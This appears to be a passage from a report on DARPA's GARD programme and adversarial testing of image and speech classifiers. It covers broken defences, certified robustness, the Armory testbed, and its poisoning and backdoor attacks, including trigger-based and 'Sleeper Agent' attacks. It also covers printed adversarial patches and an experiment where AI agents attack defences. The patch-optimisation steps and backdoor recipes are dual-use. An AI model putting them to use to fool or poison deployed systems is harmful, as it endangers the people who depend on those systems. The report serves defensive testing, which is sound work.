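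Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but many did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although almost all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks of their own. This is the study that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Many inventors had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the inventors'. One of the thirteen kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so small changes to the input made the output change abruptly and the gradient became useless.

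Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that adjust the input or the model each time it receives an image. The inventors had overestimated accuracy under attack in every case. For one defence, it fell from a reported 51 per cent to 3.7 per cent. That defence also took 518 times as long as the undefended model to classify an image.

A milder case among the nine defences is more useful to a tester. This defence was added to a model that was already robust, and its inventors reported that it raised the model's score from about 54 to 58 per cent. Part of their evidence came from running AutoAttack on the original model and testing the defended model on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to find an adversarial example, which happens often with a robust model, so most of the images that reached the defended model were unaltered photographs. In Croce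 and colleagues' tests, the defended model scored 60.9 per cent by that method but 52.2 per cent against a suitable attack, slightly worse than the model without the defence.

RobustBench avoids some of these problems by not ranking models that have zero gradients, random components or optimisation at the time of use. A military tester may not be able to exclude such models, because the contractor may already have chosen the defence.

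The mistake has continued into 2026. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with defences that give a classifier extra "dummy" labels as a trap. A standard attack pushes the image towards a dummy label, the easiest wrong answer to reach, and stops there. The defended system does not count a dummy label as an error, so AutoAttack severely overestimates its robustness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar error in privacy research, where developers had tested their defences against fixed attacks and adapted attacks recovered substantially more private data.

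### Google's exercises for testers

GARD tried to teach people to find such errors. Google Research contributed a self-study repository of what DARPA called "test dummies", simple versions of common defence ideas that are already known to be broken. Learners try to break each one. Organisations can also use the exercises to check their own testers, since a team that can't break a dummy shouldn't be vouching for a real defence.

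But success on practice defences may not carry over to real ones. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can attack defences without human help, using 24 of Google's practice defences and real defences in researchers' own code. Their best combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the practice defences but only 37 per cent of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the practice defences, but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 per cent of the real ones and Opus 4 broke 30 per cent.

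Real research code is harder to work with. Carlini and colleagues couldn't get most of the published defences they collected to run, often because the code depended on outdated libraries. People may also be better than those agents at applying what they learn from the exercises, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The experiment also suggests that agents could do some of this testing. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each must be carefully fitted to its defence. An agent that reads the description of a defence and writes an attack against it does much of that fitting. The success rates are for 2025 models, and current agents can probably do better. If so, adaptive testing may become affordable for programmes that could never have hired a specialist for each defence.

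### Certified robustness

A certificate, the kind of proof that the University of Maryland team wanted, shows that no change within a given limit can alter the model's answer. The three-input model is easy to certify for small changes. If each value can move by at most 0.04, the score can move by at most 0.24, so it must stay between 0.06 and 0.54 and the answer is always "tank".

The share of inputs that are both correct and certified gives a lower bound. For the same model and the same limit on the attacker,

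certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any given attack

If a tester can certify 35 out of 100 images and an attack leaves 60 classified correctly, the worst-case accuracy is between 35 and 60 per cent. The uncertainty comes from the 25 images that the attack did not break but the tester could not prove safe.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists several ways to certify a model. One is interval analysis, which extends the last example from a single sum to a whole network. It calculates the range of values each layer could produce and uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's. In a deep network, the ranges usually widen at every layer until they are too wide to prove anything, even about images that are safe.

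Randomised smoothing works better on large models. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the label that the model gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, greater than one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Random noise is useful here because the proof depends on how the model behaves across the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small change to the image barely moves the cloud. In practice the software estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds at a chosen level of confidence.

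The guarantee usually covers only small changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, R is about 0.32. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that length alters each value by about a fifth of one brightness level. Croce and colleagues allowed most of their attacks to change each value by up to eight levels, though on much smaller images. Changing every value in the 224 by 224 image by eight levels would give a length of about 12. A printed patch, which can turn a whole region from black to white, would be far outside the guarantee.

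Certificates also take a lot of computing time, because the model has to process many noisy copies of every image. The model must be accurate on noisy images, which normally means training it on them, and heavier noise tends to reduce its ordinary accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified limits are typically smaller than changes a person could notice, and that adversarial training, the main alternative, scales poorly to large models. No defence yet combines proof and practical robustness with reasonable computing requirements.

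### Reading a failure and a pass

A failure is firmer evidence than a pass, because the tester has an altered image that the model gets wrong, and anyone with the model can check it. The tester should still confirm that the change is within the limit and that the original label was correct. A failure may be a good reason to repair the model or run a physical test. It doesn't show whether an enemy could do the same without access to the model or the image file, or how often the model would fail in war.

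A pass is only as good as the attack behind it, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that the results are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and to details of the software. A tester can catch many bad passes with a few cheap checks:

- Raise ε until the attacker could replace the whole picture. Accuracy should collapse, and if it doesn't, the attack isn't working.
- Compare white-box and black-box attacks. An attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a black-box attack that does better suggests a hidden gradient.
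- Run PGD for more steps and from more starting points. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack had not finished.

None of these tests replaces an adaptive attack, and a model can pass all of them because nobody has yet thought of an attack that would break it. Carlini, who worked on several of these studies, reports having broken more than 30 published defences, whose inventors presumably trusted their own test results. A pass is most convincing when the testers understood the defence, had the code and the time to work on it, and had nothing to gain from the model's success.

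This makes robust accuracy an awkward contract requirement. A threshold such as "at least 70 per cent under PGD at ε = 8/255" is precise and easy to check, but a contractor who knows the attack in advance can build a defence that resists that attack and little else. The figure would be more useful to the government if the contract also required the contractor to hand over the model and the defence's source code, so that independent testers could design their own attacks.

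## The Armory testbed and the programme's evaluations of defences

Two people can run the same ART attack on the same model and report different robust accuracies because one used different images, a larger ε or an older version of a library. Two Six Technologies built Armory to remove these differences. Armory packages datasets, trained models, attacks and their settings, so a tester can change the defence and keep everything else the same. According to Armory's documentation, attacks and defences are interchangeable because each follows the corresponding ART template.

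Draper told the Open Source Initiative that ART was intended for developers and Armory for the separate group that tests systems the developers have built or the organisation has bought. He hoped Armory would let testers measure the risk of using a given system in a given way.

Two Six wrote the first code in 2019 and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Outsiders could propose changes, but only Two Six staff could accept them, according to Two Six Labs' planning document *Armory open-source strategy*. The last GARD version was 0.18.2, and Two Six moved its effort to a successor, armory-library, for CDAO. The GARD version was last changed on 19 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

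### One run, from configuration to result

Suppose a tester wants to know whether JPEG compression protects a classifier of satellite photographs. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's changes. The test goes like this:

1. The tester chooses a configuration file, a text file that names the dataset, model, attack and defence and gives the settings for each. Here the defence entry specifies JPEG compression at quality 50.
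2. The command `armory run`, followed by the file's name, starts a container, a self-contained software environment with its own copies of the machine-learning framework and other libraries.
3. Inside the container, the scenario's code reads the configuration file, loads the data and the model, and attaches the defence.
4. The model classifies the unaltered images, and Armory records its accuracy.
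5. The attack alters the images, the model classifies them again, and Armory records the robust accuracy and the size of the changes.
6. Armory saves the results in an output folder and removes the container.

The tester can also have Armory save some of the altered images, sounds or videos with the model's answers, and check whether a person would notice anything odd. To try a second defence, the tester edits the defence entry and runs the file again. Armory's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a version number can identify the exact state of the code, so someone else can rebuild it later. The same page says Armory inherited an inefficiency from ART, which accepted data in only one format, so the software had to keep converting it.

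With ART alone, a tester would have to write a script for all this, and another tester's script would probably differ in ways neither noticed.

Giving every defence the same attack makes the scores comparable, but an adaptive attack has to differ from one defence to the next. Armory therefore lets testers load their own attacks, and its code repository includes tutorials on adaptive ones. One tutorial uses a proxy model, a stand-in on which the tester builds the attack before scoring it against the defended model. This helps when the defence hides the gradient. The testbed could make an adaptive attack repeatable, but an expert still had to write it first.

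### The scenarios

Each scenario describes an imaginary system, the data, and what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Armory's *Scenarios* sets out the main ones as they stood in January 2022:

| Task | Data | Attacker's knowledge | Limits on the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the type of scene in an overhead photograph | RESISC-45: 700 images of each of 45 scene types | Black-box, white-box and adaptive | One pattern for all images, hard to notice at a glance |
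| Identify a speaker | LibriSpeech: 40 speakers, half of them women | Black-box, white-box and adaptive | One sound for all recordings, hard to notice in casual listening |
| Transcribe speech | LibriSpeech | Adaptive | Added noise at least 20 decibels below the speech |
| Recognise an action in a video | UCF101: 13,320 videos of 101 actions | Adaptive | Hard to notice, or visible but not suspicious |
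| Classify land from radar and optical images | So2Sat: about 376,000 images in 17 climate zones | Adaptive | A patch under 15 per cent of the image, on one sensor only |
| Find objects in satellite images | xView: about 78,000 images, 62 kinds of object | Adaptive | A patch under 100 by 100 pixels |
| Read traffic signs after training on poisoned data | German traffic signs: over 50,000 images of 43 signs | Black-box, white-box and adaptive | A trigger that doesn't look suspicious |

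Other scenarios used photographs of printed patches and simulated street scenes.

Several of the rules assume that a human operator is watching the system passively or not at all, so the attacker only has to avoid being noticed by someone who isn't looking closely. In the overhead-photograph and speaker scenarios, the attacker has to prepare one pattern in advance that works on every input. This rule is meant to imitate a physical attack, in which nobody can recalculate a sticker for each photograph. The video scenario allows a separate attack on each video because it assumes that the attacker made the video and had time to alter it before anyone else saw it.

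For black-box attacks, the evaluators built the attack on a substitute model. In the speaker scenario, for example, they used a model that works from raw sound as the substitute for one that works from a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time), and vice versa.

The early scenarios were less standardised than the software. Under the June 2020 rules for overhead photographs and speakers, evaluators had to judge for themselves how large a change a person would overlook, so two evaluators could choose different limits and get different scores. By July 2021 the speech-recognition scenario had a numerical limit of 20 decibels.

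The evaluations became more varied as the programme went on. The repository has configuration files for seven rounds. The fifth introduced simulated streets, and the sixth added overhead views, tracking of several pedestrians at once and poisoned sound recordings. The seventh added poisoned object detectors. The October 2022 version of Armory's *Scenarios* lists attacks in which poisoned training data can make a detector miss an object, detect one that isn't there or mislabel objects.

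Although some of the images come from satellites, none of these tasks is military. Classifying climate zones, for example, has little to do with targeting. DARPA had ruled out military data from the start.

### How Armory tests for poisoning

A poisoning test takes longer than an evasion test because Armory has to train the model on the poisoned data before it can measure anything. Armory's *Poisoning* describes four main kinds of attack on classifiers:

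- In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some images of one class, such as stop signs, and changes their labels to another class.
- In a clean-label backdoor, the labels stay correct. The attacker adds the trigger to images of the class that the model should wrongly report later, and subtly weakens their natural features so that the model relies on the trigger.
- Witches' Brew uses no trigger. The attacker makes small changes to training images so that the finished model gets a few chosen test images wrong.
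- Sleeper Agent creates a trigger that does not appear in the training images. The attacker prepares the changes on a substitute model, without knowing the design of the real one.

The triggers supplied with Armory include pictures of bullet holes, a peace sign and a "student driver" notice, and the sounds of a whistle, clapping and a car horn.

A backdoor may barely lower a model's overall accuracy, so Armory also reports the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that get the label the attacker wanted. Suppose a model correctly reads 95 per cent of a test set of 10,000 traffic signs, including all 300 stop signs. If the tester adds the trigger to the stop signs and the model misreads every one, its overall accuracy falls only to 92 per cent, while the attack success rate could be 100 per cent.

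For several of these attacks, the repository has settings for testing the same poisoned data five ways: with no defence, with activation clustering, with a related method called spectral signatures, and with two artificial filters. The "perfect" filter removes exactly the poisoned images, which shows the best result that filtering could achieve. No real defence could do this, because it would need a list of the poisoned images in advance. The other filter removes images at random. If a real filter does no better than the random one, it is not detecting the poison, even if the attack success rate falls after filtering.

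GARD's poisoning researchers also worried that a filter might throw out unusual but harmless images, such as signs covered in snow, and leave the model worse at recognising them. They divided each class into typical images C₁ and unusual ones C₂ and compared how the model did on each:

bias = (correct in C₁ / size of C₁) − (correct in C₂ / size of C₂)

If a model reads 380 of 400 typical stop signs correctly and 70 of 100 unusual ones, the bias is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. A second version of the formula counts the images that the filter removed. A third measure, perplexity, compares the classes of the wrongly removed images with those of all the clean images. The documentation gives perplexity a range of 0 to 1, but the printed formula, e raised to the KL divergence, is never less than 1, so it seems to be missing a minus sign.

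According to its documentation, the poisoning software also had a "complex and disorganized" configuration format and ignored the configuration's metrics section. The setting for the amount of poison meant different things for different attacks, so two results at "10 per cent poison" were not necessarily comparable. In a set of 50,000 images with 1,000 stop signs, a value of 0.1 poisons 100 images in a dirty-label attack on stop signs. In Witches' Brew, the same value poisons 5,000 images, or the whole target class if that is smaller.

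### Who ran the evaluations

Under DARPA's plan, Two Six maintained the testbed, and a government evaluator designed the scenarios and ran the tests. DARPA credited MITRE with producing the datasets and scenarios that Armory used, which suggests that MITRE did at least some of the evaluator's work.

The defence teams received data for development and, in most scenarios, a trained model, so that they could focus on the defence. They could replace the model if their defence needed a different design. In the traffic-sign scenario, they received an untrained model and poisoned images equal to 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training data. The evaluators could hold back a model or dataset for black-box attacks, which made it harder for a team to tune its defence to the test.

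Google's Nicholas Carlini advised the teams. According to ZDNet's *These experts are racing to protect AI from hackers*, part of his job was to make sure nobody spent years on a defence that would be obsolete before it was finished. Carlini considered defences against poisoning particularly hard to evaluate.

### What the published baselines show

Armory's published baselines are test results for the supplied models, with and without a simple stock defence that the teams were supposed to outperform. This defence was usually a common form of file compression: JPEG for images, MP3 for sound and a video equivalent.

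The table below gives image and video results from Armory's scenario pages. The land-classification figures also appear in Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation*. As in DARPA's formulas, N is accuracy without an attack, P is accuracy under attack with no defence, and B is accuracy under attack with the baseline defence, which here is the compression. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, and the final one shows the DIBD that a new defence would get if it restored accuracy to N.

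| Task and attack | Test size | N | P | B | DFOM of stock defence | Highest possible DIBD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overhead scenes, one noise pattern for all images | Not given | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Video, faint flicker | 100 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.44 | −0.17 | Not meaningful |
| Video, moderate flicker | 100 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 53 |
| Video, key frames changed by one brightness level | 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
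| Video, key frames changed by four levels | 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Land types, small patch on radar or optical image | 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Undefined |

The undefended models did very badly. A single noise pattern reduced the accuracy of a classifier of overhead scenes from 93 per cent to 6 per cent. In the land-classification test, a patch on 5 per cent of the image reduced accuracy to zero, whichever sensor the attacker chose. The sensor left alone did not help, because the model combined the two in a way that let one bad input make the answer wrong.

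Compression appears to work well against very small changes to video. It raised accuracy from zero to 81 per cent when the attacker could alter each value by about one brightness level out of 255, but to only 23 per cent at four levels. In the overhead-scene test, Armory's testers built the attack on the undefended model and reused the same images on the defended one, so the attack took no account of the compression. The 40 per cent in the table is therefore probably too high. The video attack may also have failed to account for compression, because the model's gradient does not pass easily through it, so the 81 per cent may be too high as well.

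Armory's developers knew about this problem. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, which covers the simulated streets, omits some results for defended models because the attack could not calculate a full gradient through the models' JPEG software. A high score against such an attack would have been misleading.

The video tests also used only 100 videos. At an accuracy near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the flicker results don't show whether compression helped or hurt.

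Speech recognition is scored with a different measure, the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push it above 1. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, the undefended model had an error rate of 0.10 on clean speech. The PGD attack raised it to 0.46 when the speech had 100 times the power of the added noise (20 decibels), and to 0.33 when it had 10,000 times the power (40 decibels). With MP3 compression as a defence, the rates were 0.53 and 0.36, slightly worse than with no defence. These tests used 100 recordings.

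A larger test on 1,000 recordings used the Kenansville attack, which removes parts of the sound instead of adding to it. At 20 decibels, the attack raised the error rate to 0.27, or to 0.36 with MP3 compression. Some of that difference comes from the compression, which alone raised the error rate on clean speech to 0.13.

Counting words can miss the most dangerous mistakes. If a system hears "he is a bad person" when the speaker said "good", it has made only one error. GARD therefore also measured how often an attack made the transcript contradict what the speaker said, again with 100 recordings:

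| Level of the attack | Contradictions, no defence | Contradictions, MP3 compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 5% | 7% |
| 20 decibels below the speech | 98% | 96% |
| 30 decibels below | 95% | 79% |
| 40 decibels below | 53% | 34% |

Compression helped somewhat against the quieter attacks, but the system reversed the meaning of a third of its sentences, which is too many for it to be safe. The attacker chose a specific false sentence for each recording, so the test is closer to deliberate deception than one that only garbles the words.

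One group of results on the same page covers an attack that tries to make the system transcribe a chosen phrase. The error rate falls from 0.63 to 0.11 as the attacker spends more computing time. Armory probably measured the errors against the attacker's phrase, in which case a rate of 0.11 means that the attacker got nearly every word. A reader could easily mistake the falling rate for a sign that the attack was failing.

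### Comparing the baselines with DARPA's goals

These tables leave out M, the accuracy under attack with a GARD team's own defence. Nobody can calculate the team's DFOM or DIBD without it, so the baselines can't show whether GARD met its goals, only what a team would have needed to achieve.

To meet both Phase 1 goals for the overhead scenes, a new defence had to classify just over 50 per cent of the altered images correctly. The Phase 2 goals required more than 74 per cent. The Phase 3 goal for DIBD was impossible to meet because it required 108 per cent accuracy. If a more suitable attack had reduced the stock defence's accuracy to 20 per cent, the same goal would have required only 48 per cent, and the DFOM goal would have been harder to meet, at about 89 per cent. A team's success could depend on how strong an attack the evaluators had used against the stock defence.

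The problems with DIBD are worse in the video results. When attackers changed the key frames by one brightness level, compression worked so well that even a perfect defence would have missed the Phase 1 goal of 1.3. With moderate flicker, compression saved only one more video out of 100 than no defence did, which raised the highest possible DIBD to 53. With faint flicker, compression lowered accuracy, so better defences get lower scores. A defence that raised accuracy from 51 to 60 per cent would get a DIBD of −1.3, while one that raised it to 90 per cent would get −5.6. For the land-classification test, the formula divides by zero.

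DARPA may have used stronger baselines, such as adversarial training, when it scored the teams. But DIBD often produces no usable result with the public baselines.

### What Draper thought GARD could defend

The Debrief's *DARPA GARD* quotes Turek's 2024 description of GARD as "focused on building defenses". The public baselines are better evidence about the programme's testing than about its defences. They show that Armory could run many kinds of attack and expose weak models and defences, but they measure compression rather than GARD's own defences.

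About halfway through the programme, Draper told Federal News Network that the aim was to stop any minor change, such as a sticker or a spatter of paint, from defeating a model. He said no defence would help if somebody cut the stop sign down. He also wanted a theory that would cover attacks nobody had thought of yet, but in the later podcast he said this work still had "a long way to go".

By then he didn't expect any defence to remain perfect forever, and pointed out that conventional cybersecurity had never produced one either. He hoped developers would install the best defences available and replace them as better ones appeared. ART was supposed to make replacing them quick, since developers could put a new defence written for its interfaces straight into any system that already used them.

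The history of broken defences supports this modest claim, which also means that test results can become outdated. An unchanged model that passed in 2022 may fail against an attack published in 2023. A military buyer would have to repeat the test while the system was in service, and somebody would have to keep adding attacks to the testbed.

Draper didn't think the threat was urgent at the time. He told ZDNet that conventional cyberattacks were still easier for a criminal, and that attacks on AI would increase as other defences improved. In Communications of the ACM he said that nothing had yet happened to give him nightmares, but he wanted the tools ready before something did. He told Federal News Network that GARD was working within the military to get AI systems, including the many it buys from others, properly vetted and tested before they entered service.

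## The APRICOT photographs: testing detectors with printed patches

Most of Armory's tests alter files, but a sticker for a tank has to be printed, and a camera may see it from any position. In summer 2019, before GARD's research began, MITRE gave printed patches to 20 volunteers, who photographed them in public places with their phones. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText, describes the result as the first public dataset of physical patches in real scenes. Armory later included the photographs as one of its scenarios.

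### Making a patch that works from many positions

An attack such as PGD normally fits its changes to one image. A slight movement of the camera alters every pixel, so the pattern usually stops working once someone prints it. MITRE used a method called Expectation over Transformation, which optimises the patch over many random views:

1. Pick a background from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.
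2. Turn the patch to a random angle, scale it to between 5 and 50 per cent of the image, and paste it in.
3. Run the detector and calculate the loss for the object the attacker wants it to report, such as a suitcase.
4. Adjust the patch to reduce the loss, then repeat with new views, for 500 rounds in all.

As a formula, the best patch is

p̂ = arg minₚ E[L(f(t(x, p)), y′)]

where x is the background, t the random transformation, f the detector and y′ the object the attacker wants. E is the average over backgrounds and transformations.

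Suppose one patch makes a detector 95 per cent confident that it sees a suitcase from straight ahead, but only 5 per cent confident from two other positions. A second patch makes it 50 per cent confident from all three. The second patch has the higher average (50 against 35 per cent), so the method ranks it higher. If the detector reports any object with a confidence above 30 per cent, it will report a suitcase from all three positions with the second patch, but only from straight ahead with the first.

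A patch made this way is designed to withstand only the changes its designer simulated. MITRE varied the patch's position, size and rotation but didn't simulate how it slants when seen from the side. According to *AdvScene* (2026), attackers now commonly simulate changes in perspective and brightness as well, and penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce.

### What the photographs showed

MITRE made a square and a circular patch for each of ten target objects and each of three detectors, 60 patches in all. The targets were apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. Each patch was ten inches across and printed on matte card. Each volunteer took three patches to at least five places and varied the distance, angle and lighting. The volunteers produced 1,011 photographs, and the patch generally fills about 2 per cent of the picture.

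These patches make a detector report an object that isn't there, whereas Turek's sticker hides or misnames a real one. MITRE counted a success when the detector reported something at the patch with more than 30 per cent confidence. It also pasted each patch digitally into 15 COCO images for comparison. The table gives white-box success rates, pasted first and photographed second, with small patches (under 10 per cent of the image) also shown separately:

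| Detector | Chosen object, all patches | Chosen object, small patches | Any object, all patches | Any object, small patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% / 17% | 7% / 15% | 89% / 43% | 80% / 41% |
| SSD | 23% / 6% | 3% / 1% | 70% / 20% | 53% / 14% |
| RetinaNet | 39% / 3% | 5% / 1% | 78% / 29% | 61% / 27% |

Much of the apparent gap between digital and physical attacks in the first column seems to come from patch size rather than printing. The pasted patches filled 5 to 25 per cent of the image, while 947 of the 1,011 photographs show small printed ones. Among small patches, the printed ones aimed at Faster R-CNN did better than the pasted ones. In the 11 photographs where a printed patch aimed at Faster R-CNN filled at least a tenth of the picture, the detector reported the chosen object every time.

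The rates for "any object" fall by about half or more even among small patches. They are also harder to interpret, because the detectors often labelled square patches as kites. MITRE printed no harmless patches, so it is unknown how often an ordinary bright square would have had the same effect.

Detectors reported the attacker's chosen object in 0 to 14 per cent of photographs when the patch had been designed for a different detector. The highest rate came from patches designed for SSD, which fooled Faster R-CNN more often than they fooled SSD itself.

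### Simulated streets

APRICOT's patches never change, so a tester can't adapt them to a new defence. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022), from a GARD project by Intel and MITRE, also points out that many objects in the photographs are unlabelled and that the photographs come only from ordinary cameras. It proposes using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

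CARLA lets a tester set the sun's position, fog, rain, traffic and camera movement, then rerun the scene with one of them changed. It labels every object automatically and can supply matching depth, lidar and radar data. The team used it to test a defence that removes a patch by blacking out a static background. The defence worked with a fixed camera but largely failed when the camera moved slightly. Another defence, trained on low-resolution images, misjudged the patch's position in high-resolution ones.

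The easiest way to add a patch to a simulated scene is to paste it onto the finished image, but the patch then has no shadows. Dynamic APRICOT, a later MITRE dataset, uses green screens to estimate how the light would change the patch's colours, and corrects them before pasting. The most realistic method is to apply the patch to an object inside the simulator, which then renders the patch's light and shade.

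Dynamic APRICOT lets the attacker design patches after seeing the scene. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, one attack made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99 per cent of the time, with or without JPEG compression as a defence. A second attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded 56 per cent of the time.

Armory also published results for CARLA scenes with pasted patches. They use mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for finding and correctly naming objects and penalises false detections. These are the results for undefended models, each on 20 images:

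| View | Sensors | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street | Camera | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Street | Camera and depth | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Overhead | Camera | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Overhead | Camera and depth | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

On the street scenes, the attack called Adversarial Patch raised the number of false detections from about 4 per image to 43. Adding a depth sensor helped a little, although the attacker could alter its readings too. A tester who ran only the other attack, Robust DPatch, would have thought the detector fairly safe.

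Patches also impaired software that tracks people through a video. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, the score for detecting pedestrians fell from 0.49 to 0.18, while the score for keeping track of those already detected hardly changed.

All these figures come from tests that pasted the patches onto the images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024), an Intel study partly funded by DARPA, recreated the 20 scenes from GARD's seventh evaluation and had the CARLA simulator draw the patches as part of each scene. The detector scored about 44 per cent without an attack and 38.7 per cent under an ordinary patch attack, so the simulator's light and perspective had removed most of the attack's effect.

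The team then changed the attack so that each step took the loss from the scene as CARLA drew it, but calculated the gradient through a simple perspective transformation. The same technique defeats defences with hidden gradients. The new patches reduced the score to zero. When the attacker could change each value in a picture on a wall by at most eight brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, the score still fell to 4.2 per cent.

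Xu and colleagues got a similar result with six printed photographs. The model got five right when they were unaltered, three after an ordinary PGD attack limited to four brightness levels, and none after the new attack. But the attacker needed full access to the model and had to print, photograph and correct the images up to 12 times. An enemy could rehearse this on a substitute model, though the study didn't test whether the altered images would then fool the real one, or whether a patch would work from several viewpoints.

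Simulation also leaves out features of real objects that can make an attack fail. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, an engineer at Two Six Technologies, which built Armory, describes two failures. In a simulation, squares of coloured duct tape hid a person from a detector. On a real person, the attack failed because the tape followed the curves of the body and fell into shadow. Stiff cardboard squares also failed, because they wouldn't stay facing the camera.

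### A GARD defence and the patches that beat it

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that GARD funded at Johns Hopkins and the University of Maryland. One network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. A second step assumes that the patch is square and extends the marked area to cover every square the patch could plausibly occupy. The software blacks out that area and passes the image to an unmodified detector.

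On COCO images, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels lowered the detector's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4 per cent. The defence, SAC, restored it to 45.0 per cent, or 44.0 per cent against the team's adaptive attack. Adversarial training reached 18.6 per cent. If mAP is used as the accuracy measure in DARPA's formulas, SAC has a DFOM of 0.86 and a DIBD of 7.0, with adversarial training as the baseline. These scores would have met both Phase 2 goals for images and one of the two Phase 3 goals, but they come from tests by SAC's inventors.

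SAC also worked on satellite images, where it raised mAP under attack from 5.3 to 22.1 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent without an attack. On 138 of the APRICOT photographs, it reduced the rate at which patches made the detector report the attacker's chosen object from 7.97 per cent (11 photographs) to 2.17 per cent (three). The team had trained SAC on the other APRICOT photographs, so its training data included examples of MITRE's patches.

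That familiarity was a weakness. Braunegg and colleagues had already found that a detector trained to spot squares and circles of random noise detected APRICOT's patches almost as well as one trained on adversarial patches. The noise-trained detector had apparently learned to look for garish shapes, and the researchers warned that an attacker could choose more natural colours and textures.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used an image generator to produce patches that looked like ordinary pictures of things such as dogs and cats. On a scale where the detector scores 100 without an attack, an older, noisy patch reduced the score to 2.7, and SAC raised it to 24.5. The natural-looking patch reduced the score to 11.6, and SAC made no difference. On T-shirts, the patches lowered the score to about 23 both indoors and outdoors, but this test involved only two people standing about two metres from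 a webcam.

### Patches in 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences under common conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Without a defence, patches meant to hide people reduced average precision to 31 per cent. SAC raised it to 61 per cent and NutNet, the best defence, to 77 per cent. But adaptive attacks substantially defeated most of the defences. SAC was "easily bypassed", although its inventors' adaptive attack had barely affected it.

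Natural-looking patches still defeated most defences, but they were weaker attacks. Even with no defence, average precision stayed above 70 per cent against two kinds. Retraining SAC on a wider range of patches helped a great deal, raising its score from 4 to 71 per cent against one kind missing from the new training set.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at different distances, angles and light levels. The attacks weakened as the camera moved away. Most defences that had done well in digital tests also did well on the photographs. PAD did not, although it had been one of the best in the digital tests and the most resistant to adaptive attacks. It sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image. It also took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for video.

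Retraining the detector also has limits. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly trained a detector on patches and then designed new patches to fool the retrained detector. The training helped, but the detector only partly recovered against the newest patches.

Provable defences against patches are improving for tasks simpler than object detection. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) raised the share of sign images with guaranteed protection from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent on one model, for patches covering 2.4 per cent of the image. The model has to process each image 666 times, and it only identifies signs and doesn't locate them in a scene.

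Physical testing remains uneven. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that researchers often report isolated successes and use measures that don't allow fair comparison. It proposes a laboratory test with controlled lighting, life-size cardboard figures and patches shown on a screen. *AdvScene* instead shows one fixed patch from many positions in a digital reconstruction of a real place. GARD's tools are still useful in this work. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) used ART's patch attack to design T-shirts that make a simulated car mistake pedestrians for stop signs.

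### What a military tester can use

APRICOT is an easy first check for a detector of everyday objects, but passing it is weak evidence of robustness. MITRE designed the patches for three detectors from the 2010s, and they transferred poorly even among those three.

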